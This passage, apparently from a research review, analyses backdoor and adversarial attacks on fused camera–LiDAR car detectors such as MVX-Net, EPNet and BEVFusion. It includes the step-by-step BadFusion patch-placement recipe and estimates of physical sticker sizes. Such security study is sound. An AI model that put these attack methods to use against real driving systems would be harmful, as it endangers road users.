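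Counting the boxes that shrink requires a reference size for each box. In a digital experiment, researchers can run the detector on the same scene with and without the trigger. A recording of a real car with a real sign has no matching recording without the sign, so the comparison is probably with a hand-drawn box. A detector that is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate size draws about half of its boxes too small. If any reduction counts, it could reach an ASR of about 50% without a backdoor.

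The results for weaker attacks suggest that this is a real problem. Chaturvedi and colleagues adapted two older LiDAR backdoors to the same sign and tested them on the three LiDAR-only detectors. The success rates ranged from 34% to 50%, yet poisoned mAP stayed between 71% and 87%. On VoxelNet, one of these attacks had a success rate of 49.72% and a poisoned mAP of 71.56%. Average precision cannot be much higher than the share of cars that the detector finds. If both scores cover the same cars, at least a fifth of the cars must therefore count as both correctly detected and successfully attacked, which means that the shrinkage in those cases must have been small.

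MVX-Net's poisoned mAP of 4.80% suggests that its boxes shrank much more than that. But this inference needs a clean score, which MVX-Net doesn't have, because a detector trained on data from KITTI's camera and scanner might do badly with different ones even without a backdoor. The LiDAR-only detectors had a clean mAP of about 90%, and their results under the weaker attacks confirm that they coped with the new recordings. The MVX-Net results all come from models with fairly effective backdoors, and none has a poisoned mAP above 27%, so they don't show whether MVX-Net coped too.

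Poisoned training can also damage a detector without creating a working trigger. In *BadFusion*, Chaturvedi and colleagues tried three existing image backdoors on MVX-Net. The attacks failed, but their success rates were still between 39% and 49% because, according to the paper, the model had learned to draw small boxes with or without the trigger. The damage showed in clean mAP, which fell from 94% to between 19% and 65%.

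The missing figure is the ASR on frames without the sign. Call it $u$, and let $a$ be the ASR with the sign. If the sign never makes an undersized box larger, the share of otherwise normal boxes that it shrinks is

$$\frac{a-u}{1-u}$$

If $u$ were 45%, about the average of those three failed attacks, the MVX-Net result at 15% poisoning would fall only from 96% to 93%. The result at 10% poisoning would fall from 69% to 44%, and the result at 5% from 65% to 36%. The evidence that a LiDAR-only trigger can make MVX-Net shrink boxes is therefore fairly robust to this problem, but the results at the two lower poisoning rates are not.

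Zhang and colleagues handled this better in their physical test of PIXOR by also recording 187 frames without the cargo bag and counting only missed cars as successes. Chaturvedi and colleagues also recorded frames without the sign, so they could calculate $u$ without recording more frames outdoors.

### What the camera contributes when the sign is real

The physical sign, like the cargo bag on the sedan's roof, is also visible to the camera, so this is not strictly a test of a LiDAR-only trigger. No poisoned photograph contained the sign, but an unfamiliar object on the window could still disturb the image features.

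Chaturvedi and colleagues compared signs that look alike but reflect laser light differently. They made some from copper or aluminium and printed others on paper to resemble the coated and metal ones. The figure for the coated sign is the same as MVX-Net's main result, so they presumably used that detector.

| Sign | Resizing ASR |
|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide coating | 95.91% |
| Copper | 78.43% |
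| Paper, copper look | 50.98% |
| Paper, aluminium look | 49.01% |
| Paper, white | 46.05% |
| Aluminium | 37.25% |

The paper signs scored about half as high as the coated one, which suggests that the laser reflection matters a good deal. If the sign's appearance in the image were enough to activate the backdoor, the paper signs should have done just as well.

The cause of the remaining 46% to 51% is less clear. The camera may have contributed, and the paper signs may also have activated the backdoor through the LiDAR. Chaturvedi and colleagues call the signs non-reflective, but their extended version lists paper's diffuse reflectance, the share of light it scatters, as about 0.75. That is not far below the 0.95 for titanium dioxide and well above the 0.10 or less for the metals. Alternatively, the paper signs may have had almost no effect, and MVX-Net would have drawn that many boxes too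 small without them. With an untriggered rate of 45%, the formula above would give them an effect of only 2% to 11%.

Any effect that all six signs share, such as the presence of a notice in the image or a general tendency towards small boxes, should also show up with the aluminium sign. The aluminium result therefore puts a rough upper limit of 37% on the ASR that such effects could together explain.

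That limit assumes the recordings are comparable, which the results for copper and aluminium give reason to doubt. Copper and aluminium have almost the same overall score, 0.20 and 0.21, in the reflectance model that Chaturvedi and colleagues used to choose a material. But the two metals' success rates differ by 41 percentage points, too much for chance in samples of about 50. Something outside the model must have caused the difference, perhaps the surface finish or the distances and angles at which the team recorded each sign. The same thing could explain part of the gap between the coated sign and the paper ones.

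The researchers could run a cleaner test with little extra work. They could park the car, record it from a fixed spot with and without the sign, and then swap the images between the two recordings. This would give four versions of the scene, with the sign in the data from both sensors, only the LiDAR, only the camera, or neither. The LiDAR-only version would show whether the trigger works in the form MVX-Net learned. The camera-only version would show the effect of the sign's appearance alone, and the version without the sign would provide the missing baseline.

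### Newer fused detectors

MVX-Net dates from 2019, and nobody seems to have published a test of a LiDAR-only backdoor on BEVFusion, TransFusion (a 2022 detector that fuses the sensors through object queries) or their successors. Parsons and Li's own attack covers only LiDAR detectors. Of the four earlier backdoors in their comparison, only MOBA and BadFusion involve a fused detector. They credit MOBA with results on "fusion-based detectors", but MVX-Net is the only one that Chaturvedi and colleagues tested it on.

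Researchers do attack the newer designs, but with adversarial examples, which leave a detector's weights unchanged, rather than backdoors. *AdvMTO* (2026) describes objects computed to escape detection by BEVFusion and by DeepInteraction, another fused detector. In its set-up, BEVFusion receives the current LiDAR sweep together with nine earlier ones, and DeepInteraction adds ten earlier ones, which would change how a LiDAR trigger behaves. A sign on a parked car could return about ten times as many points as in a single sweep, which might make it easier to learn. On a moving car, the points from successive sweeps might not line up, and the sign could look like a streak.

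The camera can also contribute more in BEVFusion than in MVX-Net, because its features cover parts of the grid where the LiDAR recorded nothing. This might help against attacks that make objects disappear. But joint training on false labels would still train the network to respond to the trigger, so there is little reason to expect protection against attacks that resize the predicted boxes.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It describes malware hidden inside the LiDAR unit, which an attacker activates with a signal from about 30 m away. The researchers tested it on a military-style autonomous vehicle that ran an unmodified production driving system and combined the LiDAR with untouched cameras. When the malware suppressed the returns from an obstacle, the vehicle drove into it. The attack did not involve poisoning the system's training data, so the system had not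 learned to ignore its cameras when a trigger appeared, yet the cameras still did not prevent the collision. The researchers think the system relies heavily on LiDAR for the shape of obstacles. A backdoor in such a system might only need to suppress the LiDAR evidence for a car, without overriding the camera.

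## Triggers placed only in the camera image

The camera did little to protect MVX-Net from a trigger in the point cloud. When the trigger is in the image, fusion seems to protect against some backdoors but not others. In BadFusion (IJCAI 2024), the first study of image-only backdoors in camera–LiDAR detectors, Chaturvedi and colleagues planted three older backdoors in three fused detectors, leaving the point clouds clean throughout. The older backdoors were all designed for detectors or classifiers that take only images, and none had a noticeable effect on Focals Conv-F. After the team changed the colour and position of the patch, Focals Conv-F drew undersized boxes around nine out of ten cars carrying it.

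### How much of a patch reaches the detector

All three detectors attach image features to LiDAR points, so parts of the image where no point lands contribute nothing directly. The scanner's specifications allow a rough estimate of how much of a small patch contributes directly.

The patch in these experiments measured 15 by 15 pixels. With KITTI's focal length of 721.5 pixels, it spans 15/721.5 = 0.0208 radians, or 1.19°. According to Velodyne's *HDL-64E S2 and S2.1 High Definition LiDAR Sensor User's Manual*, a scanner turning ten times a second takes a measurement every 0.173°. The S2 model, which fits KITTI's description, has 32 upper beams spaced 1/3° apart and 32 lower beams spaced 1/2° apart. (Geiger and colleagues list a horizontal spacing of 0.09°, but in the manual's table that corresponds to five turns a second.) The upper beams reach down to about 8° below the horizontal, so they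 cover nearly the whole body of a car that is 10 m away or farther. The number of points in the patch is then roughly

$$\frac{1.19}{0.173}\times\frac{1.19}{0.333}\approx 6.9\times 3.6\approx 25$$

That is 11% of the patch's 225 pixels. On the lower part of a closer car, where the lower beams land, the count is about 16 points, or 7%.

The number of LiDAR points the patch covers also changes from frame to frame. On the image, neighbouring points from the upper beams are 2.2 pixels apart horizontally and 4.2 pixels apart vertically. The patch covers six or seven columns and three or four rows, or 18 to 28 points, depending on its exact position. On a window it may cover hardly any, because glass returns few echoes.

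Chaturvedi and colleagues call these two problems trigger sparsity and trigger inconsistency. Inconsistency is worst for patches with many colours. If a patch mixes red and blue pixels, the LiDAR points may land mostly on red ones in one frame and mostly on blue ones in the next, and the network has to learn the same false label for both.

Counting pixels is a simplification, though, because the detectors sample feature maps rather than the image itself. Each location on a feature map summarises an area of the image, so a LiDAR point that lands on one pixel of the patch also picks up information about the pixels around it. The original MVX-Net, as Sindagi and colleagues describe it, takes its features from the last convolutional layer of the VGG16 network, where neighbouring locations are 16 pixels apart. Focals Conv-F works at a quarter of the image's resolution, so its map has a location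 every 4 pixels, and the LiDAR points in the patch reach nearly all of the locations there. Much of the patch's content can therefore reach the 3D computation in both detectors. Points just outside the patch can also pick up some of its content, especially in MVX-Net. But the content gets through only at LiDAR points on or near the patch, and there may be few of those if the patch is on a large window.

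### What the older attacks achieved

Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned 15% of KITTI's training data for every attack and cut the size of the labelled boxes by 75%. They tested on cars from KITTI's easy category that a clean model detected accurately. One of the older attacks, OptimizedTrigger, comes from image classification and computes the patch's colours in advance. The other two, BadDet and UntarOD, target 2D object detectors. All three fused detectors had a clean mAP of 94% to 95% when trained on unpoisoned data.

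| Detector | Attack | Resizing ASR | Poisoned mAP | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focals Conv-F | OptimizedTrigger | 5.45% | 95.02% | 94.74% |
| Focals Conv-F | BadDet | 6.91% | 94.56% | 96.36% |
| Focals Conv-F | UntarOD | 7.89% | 93.23% | 93.76% |
| Focals Conv-F | BadFusion | 90.54% | 28.00% | 95.13% |
| EPNet | OptimizedTrigger | 95.45% | 6.87% | 95.41% |
| EPNet | BadDet | 5.93% | 93.76% | 94.54% |
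| EPNet | UntarOD | 92.03% | 12.90% | 95.26% |
| EPNet | BadFusion | 92.44% | 8.30% | 95.65% |
| MVX-Net | OptimizedTrigger | 49.49% | 21.12% | 18.90% |
| MVX-Net | BadDet | 39.32% | 48.21% | 36.14% |
| MVX-Net | UntarOD | 46.74% | 37.57% | 64.98% |
| MVX-Net | BadFusion | 95.28% | 3.05% | 88.65% |

Focals Conv-F gives the clearest case of protection. The older attacks left its accuracy unchanged, with or without the patch. An image trigger may well be harder for it to learn because the camera hardly improves its boxes. Chen and colleagues report an average precision on KITTI's moderate cars of 85.19 for the LiDAR-only version and 85.32 for the version with a camera. The camera's small contribution cannot be the whole explanation, though, because BadFusion also works through the image alone and reaches 90.54%.

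(The harm is somewhat smaller than 90.54% suggests. With a poisoned mAP of 28%, nearly a fifth of the cars must count as both correctly detected and successfully attacked, so their boxes can have shrunk only a little.)

Two of the three older attacks worked on EPNet without adaptation. Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute this to EPNet's blending of neighbouring pixels, which they say gives it continuous image features instead of the sparse ones in MVX-Net and Focals Conv-F. If each LiDAR point draws on the four nearest pixels, 25 points could use up to 100 of the patch's 225 pixels at full resolution.

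The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since BadDet failed on EPNet despite the same blending. EPNet and MVX-Net were also trained differently. Huang and colleagues train EPNet's image network together with the rest of the detector, so training on poisoned labels can make it respond strongly to the patch. MVX-Net's image network stayed frozen, so only the later layers could adapt. Focals Conv-F trains its image layers but has only a few. Repeating the attacks with EPNet's image network frozen would show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from sampling.

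The older attacks' success rates on MVX-Net are weak evidence that their triggers worked, because the attacked models had learned to draw small boxes with or without the patch. Under OptimizedTrigger and BadDet, mAP was higher with the patch than without it. The patch lowered mAP only under UntarOD, from 65% to 38%, so that trigger may have had some effect.

A short calculation suggests why failed poisoning might ruin one detector and leave another unaffected. A network that cannot recognise the trigger has to fit two kinds of label to cars that look alike. Suppose 85% of the labels give the true length and 15% give a quarter of it.

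- If training penalises the absolute error, the best single prediction is the median, which is the true length. The poisoned labels have no effect.
- If training penalises the squared error, the best prediction is the average, 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.89 of the true length. With width and height reduced in the same way, every box overlaps the true one by about 0.70, right at KITTI's usual limit.

Chaturvedi and colleagues used smooth L1 loss, which is squared for small errors and absolute for large ones, with a threshold that depends on the settings. Focals Conv-F could therefore have ended up near the median and MVX-Net near the average, although the researchers didn't test this.

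### How BadFusion gets through

BadFusion uses the same detectors, the same poisoning rate and a patch of the same size, but it adapts the patch to the way fusion samples the image. For each car in a poisoned scene, the attacker does the following:

1. Project the LiDAR points onto the image and keep those on the car.
2. Slide a 15-by-15-pixel window over the car to find the position that contains the most points.
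3. Fill that window with a single colour.
4. Shrink the car's box in the label.

The patch's position addresses sparsity, because the window avoids glass and other areas with few echoes. In the training data, most patches placed this way contained 25 to 35 points, somewhat more than the estimate of 25 for an average spot. The single colour addresses inconsistency, because the LiDAR points land on identical pixels wherever they fall on the patch.

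An attacker who puts a sticker on a car has no access to the LiDAR scan that a passing vehicle will make of it. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore trained an image detector to predict the densest region of the scan from a photograph. Using predicted positions instead of the actual scan lowered the attack success rate from 96.74% to 95.28% on MVX-Net, and by less than two percentage points on the other two detectors.

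Further tests on MVX-Net give some idea of how much colour and position each contribute. BadFusion's success rate fell to 79.51% when the patch included a few pixels in other colours, as in an emoji. The older attacks did not improve with such a nearly solid patch. Their success rates stayed between 37% and 45%, and their clean mAP was only 30% to 35%. A nearly uniform colour is evidently not enough, which suggests that position is an important part of the method. The comparison doesn't fully isolate position, because the older attacks may differ from BadFusion in other ways too.

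The attacker also has to choose carefully which cars to poison. For the main experiments, Chaturvedi and colleagues picked cars so that the number of LiDAR points per patch followed a bell curve. The success rate fell to 87.01% with a left-skewed selection and to 60.57% with a right-skewed one, which also reduced clean mAP to 40%. They think the bell curve better covers the range of point counts the detector will later receive. Someone who supplies recordings could realistically make this kind of selection, since they have both the images and the scans.

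Standard defences against image triggers barely changed the attack's success rate, which stayed between 93% and 95%. In separate tests, Chaturvedi and colleagues added noise to the images, compressed them as JPEGs at 60% quality, and trained the model with unusually strong regularisation before fine-tuning it. The results for noise and compression are not surprising, because both mainly disturb fine detail, which a patch of one colour lacks.

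BadFusion fails on cars whose densest region still has too few LiDAR points. If the patch lies where the boxes of two vehicles overlap in the image, the detector may also miss the neighbouring vehicle or shrink its box.

### Why a larger patch can do worse

When Chaturvedi and colleagues trained MVX-Net with larger patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the success rate dropped from 95.28% to 62.44% and poisoned mAP rose from 3% to 45%, even though a larger patch catches more LiDAR points and so should make a better trigger. The detector had learned the backdoor only partly, but the poisoning had not damaged it in general, since clean mAP was 93%.

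They attribute this to inconsistency in the number of points per patch. Most of the larger patches contained between 38 and 55 points, a range of 17, while the range for the smaller ones was only 10. This explanation seems weak because the two ranges are almost equally wide relative to the number of points in a typical patch, at 37% and 33%.

Another of their experiments also counts against it. They trained MVX-Net with the 15-pixel patch and then tested it with patches of other sizes:

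| Patch at test time | Resizing ASR | Poisoned mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 90.06% | 14.00% |
| 15 × 15 | 95.28% | 3.05% |
| 20 × 20 | 96.74% | 1.17% |
| 30 × 30 | 97.38% | 0.30% |
| 50 × 40 | 97.72% | 0.14% |

By the estimate above, these patches contain from 11 to more than 200 points. A detector that works across that range after training shouldn't be seriously disrupted by a range of 38 to 55 during training, although this variation may affect learning a trigger more than recognising one.

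Raising the poisoning rate from 15% to 20% increased the larger patch's success rate to 84.03% but lowered the smaller one's to 91.52%. Chaturvedi and colleagues counted the additional poisoned samples and found that 443 of 800 fell within the main range of points for the larger patch, but only 342 of 800 for the smaller one. These samples must be individual cars, since 5% of KITTI's 3,712 training scenes is only 186, and the usual 15% would mean roughly 2,400 of them. This difference seems unlikely to explain a gain of 22 points for one patch and a loss of 4 for the other. The paper gives a single figure for each setting, and chance in training could account for part of the pattern. Until somebody repeats these runs, the larger patch's 62% success rate at 15% poisoning is weak evidence that fused detectors resist large patches.

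### From pixels to stickers

Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a sticker on a car, but they tested BadFusion only on edited photographs. The patch in these photographs has the same number of pixels however far away the car is, whereas a real sticker would look smaller with distance. To span 15 pixels in KITTI's images, a sticker would have to be 21 cm wide at 10 m and 42 cm wide at 20 m, which would make it easy to notice.

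A 30 cm sticker would cover about 22 pixels at 10 m, 11 at 20 m and 5 at 40 m. The digital results suggest that it would work at least 90% of the time at 10 m and 20 m. At 40 m, only about three LiDAR points would land on the sticker, and no experiment tested a patch that small. The test cars were also fairly close, because KITTI's easy category requires a car to be at least 40 pixels tall, which means a car 1.5 m high can be no more than about 27 m away.

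Shade, glare and the angle of view would also change the sticker's colour. The defence test added noise of at most 10 brightness levels out of 255, much less than the difference between sun and shadow. MOBA's reflective sign, by contrast, worked on a real car outdoors. Even a sticker that activates the backdoor only within 20 or 25 m would be dangerous in city traffic.

### Sampling, not cross-checking

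BadFusion's trigger reached the layers that combine the two sensors more reliably than the triggers of older attacks did. The point clouds were equally clean in both cases, and the false labels were just as inconsistent with them. If the clean LiDAR data had corrected the compromised image, as the argument for fusion assumes, it should have stopped BadFusion along with the older attacks.

In the disappearance attacks, Chaturvedi and colleagues moved each box in the label by halving or doubling both its forward and sideways distances from the camera. A car 20 m ahead and 3 m to the left, for instance, got a box 10 m ahead and 1.5 m to the left. Both positions lie in the same direction from the camera, so the image gives only weak evidence against the false one. The LiDAR gives very strong evidence against it because it measures distance to within about 2 cm. MVX-Net nevertheless stopped reporting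 most of the cars that carried the patch.

With larger patches at test time, slightly more boxes remained, but nearly all were in the wrong place or the wrong size. When training had moved the boxes farther away, the success rate fell from 93% with a 10-pixel patch to 87% with the largest, while poisoned mAP fell from 22% to 0.15%. So the detector was not falling back on the LiDAR when a box remained.

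The protection therefore seems to come from the difficulty of learning the trigger during training. Sampling makes some triggers too faint or too variable for the network to learn, and the clean LiDAR data may make learning slightly harder. These results give no evidence that the LiDAR limits the damage once the network has learned the trigger. An attacker can overcome the difficulty without knowing the particular model, because BadFusion used the same recipe against all three detectors.

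### Detectors that use the whole image

If sampling protects a detector, newer designs should have less protection. BEVFusion places image features on its bird's-eye-view grid whether or not a LiDAR point lands on them. Liu and colleagues shrink each camera image to 256 by 704 pixels and compute a feature map with one location for every 8 by 8 pixels. A 15-pixel square patch in the shrunken image covers about four locations, and all of them reach the grid in every frame, even if the patch is on a window.

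BEVFusion also trains its image network together with the rest of the detector, as EPNet does. Liu and colleagues point out that several earlier fusion methods froze theirs. Both differences should make image triggers easier to learn, and attackers might no longer need to look for dense regions or avoid colourful patterns.

However, a trigger placed only in the camera image might not work. Shrinking the image blurs small patterns. The network also spreads each feature over many distances and pools the features that share a grid cell, which might dilute a small patch among the features of the car and the background. LiDAR features reach the grid with accurate positions, which could make them more useful than the image for predicting a box, although the same was true of the three detectors that BadFusion successfully attacked.

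Research since 2024 offers little direct evidence on camera-only triggers against fused detectors. A survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), lists several recent data-poisoning attacks with visual triggers but names no fused 3D detector among their targets. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes vehicle camouflage computed to disturb bird's-eye-view features. The camouflage targets camera-only models and involves no poisoned training data. The paper makes it plausible that a pattern on a car can affect these features, but gives no evidence that a network with clean LiDAR input would learn the pattern as a trigger.

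A direct test would train BEVFusion on data poisoned with each of the four image attacks, once with its image network frozen and once with it trainable. If the older attacks succeed in both versions, dense features alone can remove the protection. If they succeed only when the image network is trainable, how it is trained matters more than the dense features.

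## Which sensor the backdoored model relies on

At 15% poisoning, MVX-Net learned a resizing backdoor about equally well whether the trigger was in the point cloud or the image, even though LiDAR usually matters far more than the camera for ordinary 3D detection. A detector can evidently depend on one sensor to find cars and still respond to a trigger in the other.

It therefore helps to measure two things separately. Clean reliance is how much the detector's boxes in ordinary scenes depend on a sensor. Backdoor reliance is how much the attacker's intended error depends on the part of the trigger in that sensor's data. In the simplified detector used earlier, they correspond to different weights. With one trigger variable per sensor, the detector becomes

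$$p=\sigma(a\,s_C+b\,s_L+k_C\,t_C+k_L\,t_L)$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ determine how much the model relies on the camera and the LiDAR in ordinary scenes, and $k_C$ and $k_L$ determine how much the backdoor relies on each. Ordinary scenes train only $a$ and $b$, and in the formula a large $b$ does not imply a large $k_L$. In a real network, though, the same layers process both cars and triggers, so the two kinds of reliance could be linked.

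### How joint training can neglect a sensor

One explanation for unequal clean reliance is modality competition. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, analyse a classifier with one small encoder network per modality. The classifier adds the encoders' outputs together, and training adjusts both encoders at once. (The paper calls this late fusion, but it is a single jointly trained network.)

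Each encoder starts from random weights, so by chance one of them matches the useful pattern for a class slightly better than the other. Let $\Gamma$ measure that match. Early in training it grows approximately as

$$\Gamma_{t+1}\approx\Gamma_t+\eta A\,\Gamma_t^{\,q-1},\qquad q\ge 3$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ reflects the strength of the signal and $q$ comes from the shape of the network's activation function. Because growth depends on a power of $\Gamma$, a small lead widens quickly. For example, with $q=3$ and equal signals, suppose one encoder starts at 0.011 and the other at 0.010. When the first reaches 1, the second has only reached about 0.10, so a 10% lead has become a tenfold one. By then the network classifies most training samples correctly from the first modality, the loss is falling, and little pressure remains to learn the second.

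Huang and colleagues prove that such a network can reach zero training error while one encoder, used alone, still misclassifies at least $1/K$ of test samples, where $K$ is the number of classes. This is equivalent to failing on one whole class. They also trained a product classifier on photographs and text. For some classes, such as "fabric", accuracy dropped to zero when they used only the image encoder from the jointly trained network.

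In the proof, the modalities compete separately for each class. The one with the stronger signal is more likely to win, but the weaker one still can. If a trigger behaves like an additional class, the network could learn cars mainly from LiDAR and the trigger mainly from the camera. This is only an analogy, because the theorem covers a very simple classifier that starts from random weights, while MVX-Net's image network has already learned to find objects before joint training begins.

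*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta et al., 2025) offers another explanation. In the layers that combine the modalities, a neuron may respond both to useful LiDAR features and to noise from the camera. Training can't suppress the noise without also losing the LiDAR features, so the noise stays and cancels out the benefit of the camera's useful features. The network ends up ignoring the camera, which is called modality collapse.

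According to the paper, neurons come to mix features in this way because gradient descent tends to concentrate its updates on a few directions, so features have to share them. The paper's lower bound on the probability that a neuron mixes modalities is 1/2 when the two encoders' outputs are equal in size, and 2/25 when one output is four times as large as the other.

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the theory on hospital records and a dataset of digits in images and sound, not on driving data. The theory seems plausible for detectors that spread camera features along rays, since many of those features land at the wrong depth and act as noise. However, collapse on clean data would not make a detector immune to a camera trigger, because the camera's features still enter the network and using them helps it fit the attacker's labels.

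### What happens when a sensor is late or missing

In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues delayed one sensor's data to measure how much detectors with published, unpoisoned weights rely on each sensor. Their attack, DejaVu, leaves the sensor readings unaltered but tampers with clocks, timestamps or messages on the vehicle's network, so that the detector combines a current reading from one sensor with an old one from the other.

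On KITTI, delaying the LiDAR by one frame (a tenth of a second) cut MVX-Net's mAP for cars from 84.1 to 9.7. Delaying the camera by up to five frames lowered it by at most one point. For pedestrians, mAP stayed at 87.6 at every camera delay, so these weights seem to use the image very little.

The drop to 9.7 exaggerates the LiDAR's role, though. An old scan shows cars where they used to be, and a box 4 m long fails KITTI's usual overlap limit of 0.7 once it is more than 0.71 m too far forward or back, which happens within one frame at a relative speed of about 25 km/h. The result therefore shows that MVX-Net takes a car's position from the LiDAR, but not whether the camera helps detect the car, which is what matters for a disappearance attack.

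BEVFusion depends more on both sensors. On nuScenes, its mAP was 68.4 with current data, 57.6 with a delayed camera, 48.6 with a delayed LiDAR and 24.8 with both delayed. When the LiDAR was delayed, a current camera image almost doubled the score. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the scores hardly change between delays of one and five frames, whereas older data should fit the current scene progressively worse, as they did for MVX-Net.

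Shahriar and colleagues also tested a network that tracks cars from frame to frame, and found that the camera mattered more for this task. Delaying the camera by three frames lowered tracking accuracy from 82.1 to 22.1, while LiDAR delays lowered it by less than two points. Delaying both streams equally did little harm, so the problem appears to be the camera lagging behind the LiDAR rather than the age of the images. Which sensor a model relies on when no trigger is present thus depends on the task as well as the sensors. Recognising a trigger is another task, and a detector's performance on cars need not predict how well it recognises triggers.

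Removing a sensor altogether is a more direct test. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MetaBEV*, report that their detector still gives satisfactory results without one of its sensors, where existing methods fail. For the UniBEV paper, Wang and colleagues rebuilt MetaBEV from its description, because its code was not public, and compared it with BEVFusion and their own detector. The nuScenes mAP scores were:

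| Detector | Both sensors | LiDAR only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 58.7 | 49.1 | 22.6 |
| MetaBEV (rebuilt) | 62.5 | 57.8 | 25.9 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |

Removing the cameras lowers the detectors' scores by 5 to 10 points, and removing the LiDAR lowers them by 29 to 37. All three detectors were trained with modality dropout, which randomly withholds one sensor's features in some samples. A detector trained without it would probably lose more, partly because it had never received an empty input (BEVFusion, for instance, fills the missing features with zeros). Removing a sensor from such a detector would therefore measure the effect of unfamiliar input as well as reliance on the sensor.

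UniBEV can also be used to check for modality competition. When Wang and colleagues trained its camera and LiDAR branches separately, the branches scored 36.9 and 57.8. The jointly trained detector scored 35.0 with cameras alone and 58.2 with LiDAR alone, so joint training hardly held back either branch. Modality dropout may have prevented competition by making each branch work alone some of the time. LiDAR still dominates here even though the camera branch learned nearly all it could, presumably because only LiDAR measures distance.

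### Small contribution, large vulnerability

In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that an attacker who controls only the camera image can do considerable harm, even if the camera contributes little to the boxes. They tested six fused detectors, all trained on clean data. They left the LiDAR data untouched and computed adversarial patches for the camera images, adjusting the pixels by gradient descent until the detector's confidence scores fell.

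In one version of the attack, the patch lies on the road and is meant to hide everything near it. Two groups have each published a detector called BEVFusion, and Cheng and colleagues call Liu and colleagues' version BEVFusion-MIT and the other BEVFusion-PKU. The patch lowered BEVFusion-PKU's mAP from 82.4 to 35.3 and BEVFusion-MIT's from 88.6 to 55.3. The mAP of the other four detectors changed by little more than a point at most. Both BEVFusion designs place image features on a grid even where there are no LiDAR points, which may be how a patch on the road can affect the cars around it. The test covered 375 frames from selected scenes, so the clean scores are higher than on nuScenes as a whole.

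In the other version, the patch is on the object that the attacker wants to hide. This worked on all six detectors and lowered the object's average confidence score from 0.728 to 0.156, while the detection of other objects hardly changed. For five of the detectors, Cheng and colleagues also list published mAP scores with and without the camera, so one can compare the camera's normal benefit with the damage it allows:

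| Detector | mAP, LiDAR only | mAP, both sensors | Target's score, no patch | Target's score, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 57.6 | 66.4 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 64.9 | 67.9 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| TransFusion | 65.5 | 68.9 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.2 | 69.9 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 60.9 | 65.4 | 0.894 | 0.189 |

DeepInteraction gains less than one point from its camera, but a patch in the image removes 83% of the target's score. BEVFusion-MIT gains the most, nearly nine points, and its target's score falls by the smallest proportion, 69%. Five detectors are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that detectors that benefit less from the camera are less vulnerable to attacks through it.

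The harm depends on both the weight of a feature and how far the attacker can move it. In a simplified model by Cheng and colleagues, changing an image feature by $\Delta$ changes a fused feature by $w\Delta$, where $w$ is the weight that connects them, so an attacker can make up for a small $w$ with a large $\Delta$. In the simplified detector, the image contributed 3 and the point cloud 4. A removal test takes away the image's contribution, which leaves 4, and the detector still reports the car with a probability of 0.98. The test doesn't cover a patch that drives the image's contribution to −8, which makes the total −4 and lowers the probability to 0.02.

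Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, compared attacks through the two sensors on the same detector, EPNet. They digitally placed an object on the roofs of cars in KITTI and adjusted its shape to mislead the LiDAR side, its colours to mislead the camera side, or both. The success rate is the share of previously detected cars that EPNet then failed to detect with an overlap above 0.7:

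| Object on the roof | Cars no longer detected |
|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 5.45% |
| Adjusted shape, grey | 5.91% |
| Sphere with adjusted colours | 48.64% |
| Adjusted shape and colours | 63.19% |

The shape alone had almost no more effect than a plain sphere. The image may be so much more effective because it is dense, whereas the LiDAR records only scattered points on the object. The attack also had less freedom with the shape because the researchers imposed a smoothness penalty and a size limit. They suggest that image features make EPNet more robust to LiDAR attacks, and note that it proposes many boxes per car, which are hard to suppress all at once.

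Frustum-PointNet first finds cars in the image and then examines the LiDAR points in those regions. On this detector, the LiDAR-only attack succeeded on 34% of cars, but a plain sphere already hid 24%. The image-only attack succeeded on 43%, so attacking through the image was more effective on both detectors.

These attacks exploit weaknesses in models trained on clean data, so they don't show which sensor a planted backdoor would depend on. To find that out, researchers have to test the poisoned model with each part of the trigger separately.

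### When the backdoor follows a different modality

Han, Wu and colleagues studied this question in *Backdooring Multimodal Learning* for audio-visual speech recognition, in which a model transcribes speech from sound and a video of the speaker's lips. Earlier work had found that audio matters more than video for ordinary transcription. Han and colleagues planted a backdoor that inserts the word "Consider" into the transcript. The audio trigger was a recording of "Hi, Siri" laid over the first second, and the video trigger was a white 5-by-5-pixel square in a corner of the picture.

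With 0.05% of the training data poisoned (23 of 45,839 samples), the video trigger succeeded 88% of the time and the audio trigger 58%. The model learned the backdoor more easily from video, the modality that matters less for its normal task. Each figure is an average over ten runs, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the difference.

However, the difference appears only when poisoned samples are very scarce. When they made up 0.1% of the data, both triggers succeeded about 95% of the time. The difference also depends on the triggers. Han and colleagues measure each modality's contribution as its share of the two success rates combined. Video's share was 60% with the 5-by-5 square and 52% with a single white pixel. The finding therefore holds for these triggers at a very low poisoning rate, and a louder or longer audio trigger might have reversed it.

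In a second task, visual question answering, text dominated both the normal task and the backdoor. The model answers a written question about a photograph, and earlier work found that it depends mainly on the question. Han and colleagues used one extra word as the text trigger and a blue square as the image trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the word succeeded every time on all five models tested, while the square succeeded 50% of the time on one model and never on the other four. These models receive the photograph through a pretrained object detector, which may have discarded much of the square. MVX-Net's frozen image network could have weakened a camera trigger in the same way, but it did not block BadFusion's patch.

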